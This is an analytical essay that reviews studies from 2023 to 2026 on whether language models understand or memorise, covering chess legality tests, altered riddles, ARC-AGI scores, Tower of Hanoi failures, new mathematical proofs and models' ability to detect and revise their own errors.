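Researchers in 2025 used the term "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great, for cases in which a model explains a concept correctly but can't apply it. A test for it first asks the model to define a concept, then to recognise or produce an example. A model might explain that an ABAB poem rhymes its alternate lines, then write one in which they don't rhyme. An exam can ask only a few questions, so it relies on the assumption that people who answer them correctly could also answer the ones it leaves out. If this assumption fails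 for models, a high exam score is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

This kind of test can mislead because applying a concept is often harder than defining it. Many football fans can state the offside rule and still misjudge a fast attack. The gap between perfect definitions and performance on a 13-state automaton is therefore weak evidence of Potemkin understanding. Repeated failures on easy examples would be much stronger evidence, especially if people who know the definition get those examples right.

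### Chess positions that nobody has played

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reduces the problem of unequal difficulty by checking whether a model's moves are legal. Good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules for moving pieces are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should rarely suggest an illegal move.

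They used three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To create less familiar ones, they made ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the least familiar, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They gave each model a position as a line of text and asked for the best move. Two of the newer models, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, suggested illegal moves at these rates:

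| Model | Familiar openings | Ten random moves each | Pieces placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Claude's last figure is partly due to the format of the test. The researchers asked for a brief answer in a fixed layout and limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens. In 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude started reasoning in ordinary text and ran out of space, and nearly all of these replies counted as illegal moves. Without them, its rate of illegal moves was 54.3%, still far above 2.2%, so the format doesn't explain most of the increase.

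Legal moves may also be harder to find in the random positions. The player to move can already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. In one example, GPT-5 tried to capture with a knight and left its king in check. Nobody tested people on the same positions, although it's hard to believe competent players would make illegal moves in half of them.

Pleiss and colleagues also measured how good the moves were, using a chess engine that values positions in hundredths of a pawn. The loss from a move is how far the engine's value drops after it, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from about 846 to 299 in the random positions and from about 51 to 12 in the familiar ones.

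The researchers point out that the loss in random positions was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones before this change and about 25 times after it. They suggest that the chain of thought mainly amplifies memory. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287. The ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions, which was already small, fell by a larger proportion. It seems more natural to conclude that reasoning helped a great deal in random positions but left GPT-5 still playing badly there, since a loss of 299 is like giving away a knight with every move.

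### Changing the numbers

Random chess positions differ from familiar ones in many ways. A more controlled test changes only the names or numbers in a known problem. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark based on school maths problems. It keeps the solution steps the same and replaces the people, objects and values (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, 2026). A model that knows the method should do equally well on every version.

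Changing the numbers can still make a problem harder. If a question about 6 boxes of 10 pencils becomes one about 67 boxes of 48, a model may set up the calculation correctly and then get the multiplication wrong. Results from 2024 are also weak evidence about later models, many of which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

In a more recent experiment, models seem mostly to have recalculated their answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on school maths problems in 11 languages. For each model and language, they kept only the problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any chain of thought, because these are the ones it is most likely to have memorised.

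They then changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong. A model that had merely memorised the old answer should often repeat it. When the models had to answer immediately, they gave the old answer to between 27% and 52% of the problems, depending on the model and language. With a chain of thought, they did so for between 12% and 32%. These figures overstate memorisation, because a problem counted if even one of ten attempts gave the old answer. About 10% of the edits also hadn't changed the correct answer, according to a check by another model.

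Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely recomputed their answers. This is plausible, but changing the numbers alone doesn't establish it, because they measured only how often the models repeated the old answer. A model that guessed at random would also rarely repeat it.

In a second test, the researchers reworded and reordered the problems but kept the numbers, so the correct answers stayed the same. The largest model got 81% of the English problems right when it answered immediately and 99% with a chain of thought. In Swahili it got 83% and 92%. A model that had linked each answer to the exact wording of its problem shouldn't do this well. Scores would probably have fallen somewhat below 100% even without rewording, because the researchers had chosen problems that each model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck.

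Together, the two tests are good evidence that these models weren't just reciting answers to school maths problems. The evidence doesn't extend to harder problems. On questions from a mathematics competition, the same models rarely got the answer right without a chain of thought.

### A different alphabet

Researchers can also change the rules of a familiar task. If abcd becomes abce, most people will say that ijkl becomes ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Early GPT models could solve such puzzles too, but they had seen the alphabet many times. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with a rearranged alphabet or with symbols instead of letters, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*.

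One altered alphabet swapped b and u, so the letter after t was b. A puzzle that called for replacing the last letter with the next one would then turn qrst into qrsb instead of the usual qrsu. People did well on both the ordinary and the altered puzzles, but the models did worse on the altered ones. Mitchell considers acting reliably in new situations to be the core of understanding, so for her this result counted heavily against the models.

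These puzzles are called counterfactual tasks because they ask what would follow if the rules were different. Other studies from 2023 and 2024 used the same idea, for example by asking for sums in base nine, where 7 + 5 is written 13 (one nine and three ones). The new rule is no more complicated than the old one, so these tests are good at exposing answers that come from habit.

A wrong answer can still have more than one cause. A model that writes qrsu may not understand the analogy, or it may have lost track of the order of the new alphabet. Asking it which letter comes after t in the new alphabet would help distinguish these causes. If it answers "b" but still writes qrsu, it has learned the new order but fails to apply it. If it answers "u", it hasn't learned the new order, and we learn little from the puzzle about its grasp of analogy. The models in these studies are now several generations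 old, so the results are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

### The same logic in disguise

Borah and colleagues kept the rules and the answer but made the wording much more convoluted. They wrote 1,108 questions about logic, family relationships, number series and directions. Their main results for GPT-5, without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, were:

| Task | Original | Disguised |
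|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98% | 56% |
| Family relationships (most complex version) | 52% | 45% |
| Number series | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | 64% | 44% |

Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both the original and disguised questions. If their scores are typical, disguising the questions barely affects people, which leaves nearly all of GPT-5's 42-point drop in logic unexplained, but two people are a very small sample. GPT-5's drop also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82% on the original logic questions and 61% on the disguised ones. This halved the drop, mainly by lowering its score on the original questions.

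The direction questions are a reasonable test. In one example, a person walks 5 km north and 3 km east. In the disguised version, the person walks 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. The detours cancel out, so both routes end in the same place. The longer route has more steps to track, but anyone who understands directions can follow it.

Several of the other rewrites don't mean the same as the originals. One changes "A is the brother of B" to "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". But B's sister-in-law could be the sister of B's wife, in which case her husband wouldn't be B's brother. A model that notices this may correctly refuse to draw the expected conclusion and be marked wrong.

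The study's logic example has a smaller flaw. It replaces "Humans are mammals" with a denial of the statement "if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal". In standard logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The new version therefore means that every human is a mammal and that something exists which isn't an animal. The second claim is true, but it wasn't in the original. Two annotators had checked the rewrites, which shows how hard it is to reword a logical statement without changing its meaning.

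Some of the number series are unfair for a different reason. They replace each number with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Nobody could recognise the pattern without a computer or a list of hashes. In one example, GPT-5 did decode the hashes, presumably because lists of hashes for small numbers are common online. It then worked out that the missing number was 31, but answered with the number that would come after the end of the series. The question was supposed to prevent the use of memory, but the model could only decode the series by remembering the hashes.

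Borah and colleagues also applied a statistical test for memorised text to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. On the family puzzles, scores were between 55% and 60% for the originals and as high as 82% for the disguised versions. They interpret the higher scores as greater reliance on memory, but the model could hardly have memorised the disguised puzzles, which were newly written. The test was probably detecting something else, such as the puzzles' strange wording.

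### Riddles with the trick removed

In a familiar riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and get one each. The usual answer is that they are three people, a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead, they can be four people. A solver who recognises the riddle and still gives the usual answer will be wrong, because three people with one fish each account for only three of the four fish.

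In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and had 100 people each answer three genuine riddles and three altered ones. They also checked the models' memory directly by showing them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. This is a better check than hiding a single word, because it's hard to reproduce most of a riddle by guessing.

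| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 85% | 51% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| People | 51% | 81% | |

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. This is strong evidence that memory interfered with the models' answers.

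But a model that has memorised a riddle doesn't necessarily make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recite the same share of the original riddles, yet Gemini did very well on the altered versions and Claude did badly. A model can apparently recognise a riddle and still take account of a change in the question.

Gemini's result also shows a weakness in comparing drops in score. Its score fell by 10 points while people's rose by 30, which leaves 40 points unexplained, yet Gemini did better than people on both sets. The comparison assumes that people's scores depend only on how hard the problems are to work out. Most people had to solve the genuine riddles from scratch, while the models probably remembered many of them. The score on the altered riddles is more informative here than the size of the drop.

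Questions ending in "How is this possible?" usually do have a trick, so one could argue that it is reasonable for the models to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that a good reasoner would still check whether the question needs one. People who saw the same wording rarely looked for a trick in the altered riddles, which supports this reply.

A better objection is that people had more opportunity to think. They had no time limit, while the researchers tested every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment shows that most of these models tend to give the stock answer when they respond quickly, but not what they would say after working through the question.

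### When a failure is the test's fault

Whether a failure shows that a model lacks an ability depends partly on what else could have caused it. The tests with Claude's cut-off chess replies and the ambiguous sister-in-law were clearly unfair, because a system with the ability could still lose marks. An unfamiliar format can also make a capable system lose marks. Many chess players, who are used to looking at a board, would struggle with a line of letters and numbers, even though it contains the same information.

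The best way to find the cause is to remove one obstacle at a time. Pleiss and colleagues suggest giving models a list of the legal moves and asking them to choose one. If a model then played well in random positions, its main problem would be working out which moves are legal. If it still played badly, it would also be poor at judging moves. If Claude Opus 4.6 solved the altered riddles with its reasoning mode on, we would conclude that it has the ability but doesn't always use it. That inconsistency would still matter to someone who needs a quick and reliable answer.

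People found some of Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems hard, so a model's failure on those is poor evidence that it lacks something people have. Failure on the altered riddles is better evidence, because people solved 81% of them. When most people can solve a clear problem and a model repeatedly fails it despite having time to reason, it is fair to say that the model lacks the ability the problem requires, at least for problems of that kind.

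Correct answers need the same scrutiny. An "unseen" problem may closely resemble one in the training data that the researchers didn't find, and a shortcut can give the right answer even to a new problem. Pairs like the fishing riddles help because the remembered answer to one version is wrong for the other.

The newest models in these studies are from early 2026, and their results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided the riddle mistake, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often made it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also suggested illegal moves in more than half of the random chess positions. All of these results come from models using little or no extended reasoning. GPT-5 played much better when it reasoned for longer, so these failures may not persist with more reasoning.

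None of these studies tested the stronger models released since then. Running the same tests again may not show whether those models reason better, because the researchers have published many of their problems, including all 30 pairs of riddles. The newer models may have trained on them, so a higher score could come from memory. A fair test would need newly altered riddles.

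## Does solving new and hard problems show understanding?

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so success on new problems is the strongest behavioural evidence that a model does more than retrieve answers. Altered riddles test for the same thing, but remembering the original riddle can still help or mislead the model. A model that solves an open problem in mathematics must have worked out at least part of the solution itself, unless someone had already published the solution and experts had missed it.

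A new answer can come from a process that involves little understanding. A program can find an unknown factor of a large number by trying one divisor after another, and in the 1990s a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov largely by brute-force search. A language model might solve a new problem by combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, or by using a rule that happens to work in that case. We also can't infer much from one success about how the model will do on the next problem unless we know how often it fails on similar ones.

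### Puzzles and games with unstated rules

In 2019, François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the second grid might be a copy of the first without its top and bottom shapes. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use basic ideas such as objects, counting and position. They vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering one solution shouldn't help much with the next.

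Scores rose quickly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the puzzles. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a different set. People had averaged 64% on a set somewhat easier than the competition's. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, scored 37.6% in late 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% the following July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

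ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions this takes. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are for the same benchmark set, but the model could keep more of its earlier work in one set-up than in the other. The Standard set-up is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can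 go on using them. Astra's scores at different settings for reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard set-up and maximum effort. Keeping its earlier work evidently helped it more than extra reasoning at each step.

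The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing companies. News reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard set-up. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, is still very fast. OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were retained reasoning and condensed context. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without such settings keeps the comparison fair.

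The 99.9% seems at least as informative for judging whether Astra understood the games, because the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter also supplies memory rather than strategy, unlike a program that researchers had built by hand to help Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that, with that program, Claude scored 97.1% on a game the program was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score was therefore mostly due to the people who wrote the program.

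Later models have also done very well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The list doesn't describe the set-up, but it gives 99.95% for GPT-6, so these scores probably aren't comparable with the 62.7%. Success on the older puzzles doesn't guarantee success on the games. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

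The small number of actions Astra used is further evidence that it worked out the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calculated each median from the people who completed that level. A program that tried moves at random until something worked would need many more actions.

Astra also wrote notes in a compact shorthand of its own. One note gave the coordinates of the control for each operation, and another recorded the turn, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. These notes resemble the board record that Li and colleagues found inside Othello-GPT, except that Astra wrote them out. In the Standard set-up, the notes were Astra's main link to its earlier reasoning, so they probably guided its moves. Researchers could test this by changing a coordinate in the notes and checking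 whether Astra clicked in the wrong place.

ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that it shows Astra has general intelligence. Its reasons are that the games are small, their mechanics never vary at random and each has a fixed goal. Some of the games are public, so developers can train models on games of the same kind. Astra may have had more practice than the human players, even if it had never seen the games in the test.

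### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues tested whether models that solve ARC puzzles find the rules the designers intended. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". They asked for both the finished grid and the rule that produced it, then sorted the rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted the examples, and incorrect ones.

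The researchers gave the models each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour, and the numbers were meant to be arbitrary. In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Claude found this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. It fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude and Gemini sorted the least common colours by number and picked the second, which happened to be right.

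With medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 and Gemini based about 27% of their right answers on unintended or incorrect rules. The figure was about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. People also described their rules in terms of objects and shapes more often, while the models referred more to cells, rows and numbers.

These figures make the difference between models and people look more certain than it is. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. If all of those rules had been unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so numbers standing for colours couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues grant that people might take similar shortcuts with tables of numbers. They reply that others had treated high scores on those same tables as evidence of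 humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails whether or not people would take the same shortcuts.

It also matters whether a stated rule describes what the model did. The finished grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which is reassuring, but a model could have found the answer some other way and written a suitable rule afterwards. The researchers also ran 48 of the puzzles three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half the cases. A single answer therefore doesn't show that a model treats the puzzle the same way each time.

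Scoring only the output grids can also underestimate a model's grasp of the concepts. When the models received pictures, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles, even with Python, but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe what should happen without being able to draw it.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few examples always fit many rules. The grids give no reason to treat the middle position as more important than the order of the colour numbers. The choice of rule does matter for generalisation, because someone who has the intended rule, "pick the middle one", will still be right after the colours change. The most useful extra test would be to renumber the colours and ask again, since Claude's rule for the middle colour would then often fail.

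The three models date from 2025, and no comparable study covers GPT-6 Astra. A rule that works by coincidence is also easier to expose in a game, because the player has to predict the effects of many moves in a row and a bad prediction soon leads to extra actions. Astra played efficiently, so it probably did not rely mainly on such rules, although its rules may still have been narrower than a person's.

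### The 32,767 moves

Some problems are hard because they are long, even when the method is well known. In a 2025 paper called "The Illusion of Thinking", researchers at Apple gave reasoning models several puzzles and made each one gradually longer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, they found a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions.

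The best known of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time to another peg and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move a stack of n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1.

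Fifteen discs therefore take 32,767 moves. The models had to write out every move, and at about seven tokens each, the full solution comes to about 229,000 tokens. Critics objected that this was more than the models could write, so the test measured the length of their replies. They also found that another puzzle, about getting pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

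These objections are right about the longest puzzles and the impossible ones, but they don't explain all the failures. The models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, and eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 1,800 tokens, which fits easily in a reply. Telling the models the procedure didn't help much.

A better explanation may be that longer solutions give the model more chances to make a mistake. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every move was correct. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It would solve the puzzle with five discs (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, with eight discs (255 moves) in 8%, and with ten discs (1,023 moves) almost never. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. Even with 99.99% accuracy per move, it would solve fifteen discs (32,767 moves) only about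 4% of the time.

A person who explains the procedure perfectly would probably also slip somewhere in 32,767 moves, and we wouldn't say that they didn't understand it. But they could notice that the discs were in an impossible position and go back. The language researcher Tal Linzen, whose laboratory published similar results, says that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call this reasoning. That is reasonable to ask of a tool, but it is stricter than what we ask of people who understand something.

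Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right, but his company makes those models, and he said it would be interesting to go back and test this. A model could get around the limit on length by writing a short program that prints all the moves, but that wouldn't settle the argument about retrieval, because many textbooks contain such programs.

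### New mathematics

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because they have no textbook answer to copy. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved one of them, the unit distance problem, in a single attempt in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, but squashing the square until one diagonal also has length 1 gives five. The hard part is working out how the largest possible number of pairs grows as you add more points.

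Even Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a critic of many claims about AI reasoning, responded to this result by saying "We are in wondrous times". Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct despite the secrecy around commercial models, but that secrecy makes it harder to judge how the model found the proof. Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but according to Quanta Magazine, the company released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

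OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when you remove any one line, you can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. This is the company's own claim, made in passing in its post about ARC-AGI-3, so it is weaker evidence than a proof that independent mathematicians have confirmed.

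FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has declared the tier saturated, so OpenAI's report isn't the only evidence for the result. But a program marks only the final answers, so, as with ConceptARC, a model could get the right answer from an argument with a gap in it. The score is therefore very good evidence that the model can solve this kind of problem, but weaker evidence that it had a valid argument for each answer.

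In October, OpenAI released several hundred manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many contain proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For these, people mainly need to check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so not every manuscript can be counted as an established theorem.

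Other successes depend on more than a language model. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on the proof checker Lean. When ordinary software rejects bad attempts, the language model only needs to produce a good one occasionally. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker is reliable, the whole system can look as if it is almost never wrong. Chen and colleagues would count such successes as evidence about the distributed system. Bubeck says the unit distance proof was different because the model produced it by its own reasoning, without Lean.

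### Recombining known steps

Kambhampati thinks even unaided reasoning models mostly perform what he calls approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. A model has learned from a huge number of worked solutions, and its chain of thought adds text that makes a useful continuation more likely. He compares this to mumbling to jog your memory. On this view, the model puts together a plausible result from familiar kinds of steps, without necessarily applying a general procedure. Whether the written steps help produce the answer is a separate question.

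The hypothesis fits some of the evidence well. It explains why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, which makes it easy to reward examples of successful steps. It also explains why a model might solve a difficult problem and then fail to carry out a simple algorithm for long enough. Kambhampati uses the term "inference horizon" for the limit on how far a model can follow steps like those in its training. He thinks the Apple researchers' tests had reached that limit, but he considers the question open.

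Bubeck replies that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. The new proofs partly support him, because the model couldn't have retrieved a whole proof that didn't exist. But they don't show that the model reasons like a human, since approximate retrieval could combine old steps in new ways.

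*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) makes a similar argument. It distinguishes finding an example of a known kind of object from inventing a new kind. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for instance, found better constructions for problems that already specified what to look for. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois wanted to know why a formula with roots can solve some equations of the fifth degree and not others. He could not have learned this from a list of solved equations. He associated each equation with a group, which records the ways of rearranging its solutions that preserve the relations between them, and showed that the structure of this group determines whether such a formula can solve the equation.

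Gangloff argues that a system which only recombines known building blocks could never take that kind of step, however long it ran. This applies to current models only if they are such systems, which Gangloff accepts is inferred from their results so far and not proved. Requiring that kind of step also sets a very demanding standard for understanding. Most mathematicians never invent anything like group theory, and a student can understand Galois's proof without being able to have thought of it. If a model introduced a fruitful new concept without being asked, the view that models work by approximate retrieval would be much harder to defend, but failing to do so wouldn't show that a model doesn't understand the concepts it already uses.

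A more practical test would compare a model's scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems that need equally long solutions. Researchers could invent the rules of a small formal game, generate thousands of problems that each take 20 steps, and check the solutions with a program. If the model relies on approximate retrieval, its scores should fall more than people's do as the problems become less like published ones.

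In another test, researchers could measure the accuracy of each move in the Tower of Hanoi instead of the whole solution. A model that applies the procedure should be about as accurate per move with twelve discs as with six, apart from any trouble it has with very long text. If it is imitating solutions it has seen, its accuracy per move should drop once the solution is longer than most published ones.

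Judging Kambhampati's hypothesis by these tests requires a definition of "familiar". If familiar problems are those with wording or solutions similar to problems in the training data, then near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games are already strong evidence against the hypothesis, provided the games really are unlike those used in training. If two problems can be similar just because both involve moving objects around obstacles, almost any success could count as retrieval, and retrieval would be hard to distinguish from reasoning. Outsiders also can't check how similar the problems are without the training data. Developers could, and they could also intervene on the model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board, to find out whether the model uses the same procedure on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

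Melanie Mitchell, a researcher on the ConceptARC study, says that how much this matters depends on what the system is used for. Biologists find AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures useful without knowing what statistical associations it relies on. Similarly, mathematicians can check a proof regardless of how it was produced. But when answers are hard to check, she wants systems to be right for the right reasons, because users then have to rely mostly on a system's record of correct answers to other questions.

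## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

People rarely get a long proof right on the first attempt, so they write a draft, look for gaps and repair them. A model that could do the same would be more useful on problems where nobody else can check the answer, and it would have part of what self-critical understanding requires.

Correcting a mistake involves several separate abilities. Suppose a model adds up a restaurant bill and gets £84 when the right total is £94. It might judge that its total is only 60% likely to be right. It might find the line where it forgot to carry a 1. If someone points out that line, it might redo the sum correctly from there. It might do all of this alone, or only after a user says the total is wrong.

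### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to pick out its mistakes. For example, a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. To correct itself, a model needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

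Researchers often measure how well a method detects a model's mistakes by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, describes a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe that read a model's activations scored 0.85 on one set of questions. Asking the same model whether its answer was true scored only 0.74. The activations therefore contained information about errors that the model's replies only partly reflected, although the probes worked poorly on other sets of questions.

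The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) summarises findings that models tend to overstate their confidence and that their self-assessments become less informative on unfamiliar kinds of question. It suggests that models learn how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right. Further training can help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident errors. The model then made fewer confident errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The researchers think the information was already in the model and training improved how the model turned it into a stated figure, which fits the probe result.

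A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it themselves. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Both habits interfere with correction, because a model can keep a wrong answer it chose or abandon a right one when criticized.

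### Finding the faulty step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It correctly worked out that "phone" comes before "ponderosa", but then left "hypochlorite" out of the combined list.

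People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified the first faulty step, or recognised that there was none, only 53% of the time. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its results improved on all five kinds of puzzle. Models at that time evidently had more trouble finding a mistake than repairing it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models still had trouble locating errors in maths solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

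Checking more closely doesn't fully solve the problem. When Tyen and colleagues asked models to reason about every step separately, the models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps will approve a correct ten-step solution only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60).

### The arithmetic of revision

False alarms matter because a model that doubts a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the first attempt, p the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and q the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after revision is then

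a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p

Revision helps only if the repairs, (1 − a)p, outnumber the losses, aq. In other words, p/q must exceed a/(1 − a).

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right (a = 0.80) and then corrects a fifth of its wrong answers (p = 0.20), gaining 4 right answers. If it also changes 6% of its right answers to wrong ones (q = 0.06), it loses 4.8, and its accuracy falls to 0.792. If it changes only 3% (q = 0.03), it loses 2.4, and its accuracy rises to 0.816. At this starting accuracy, the model improves only if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

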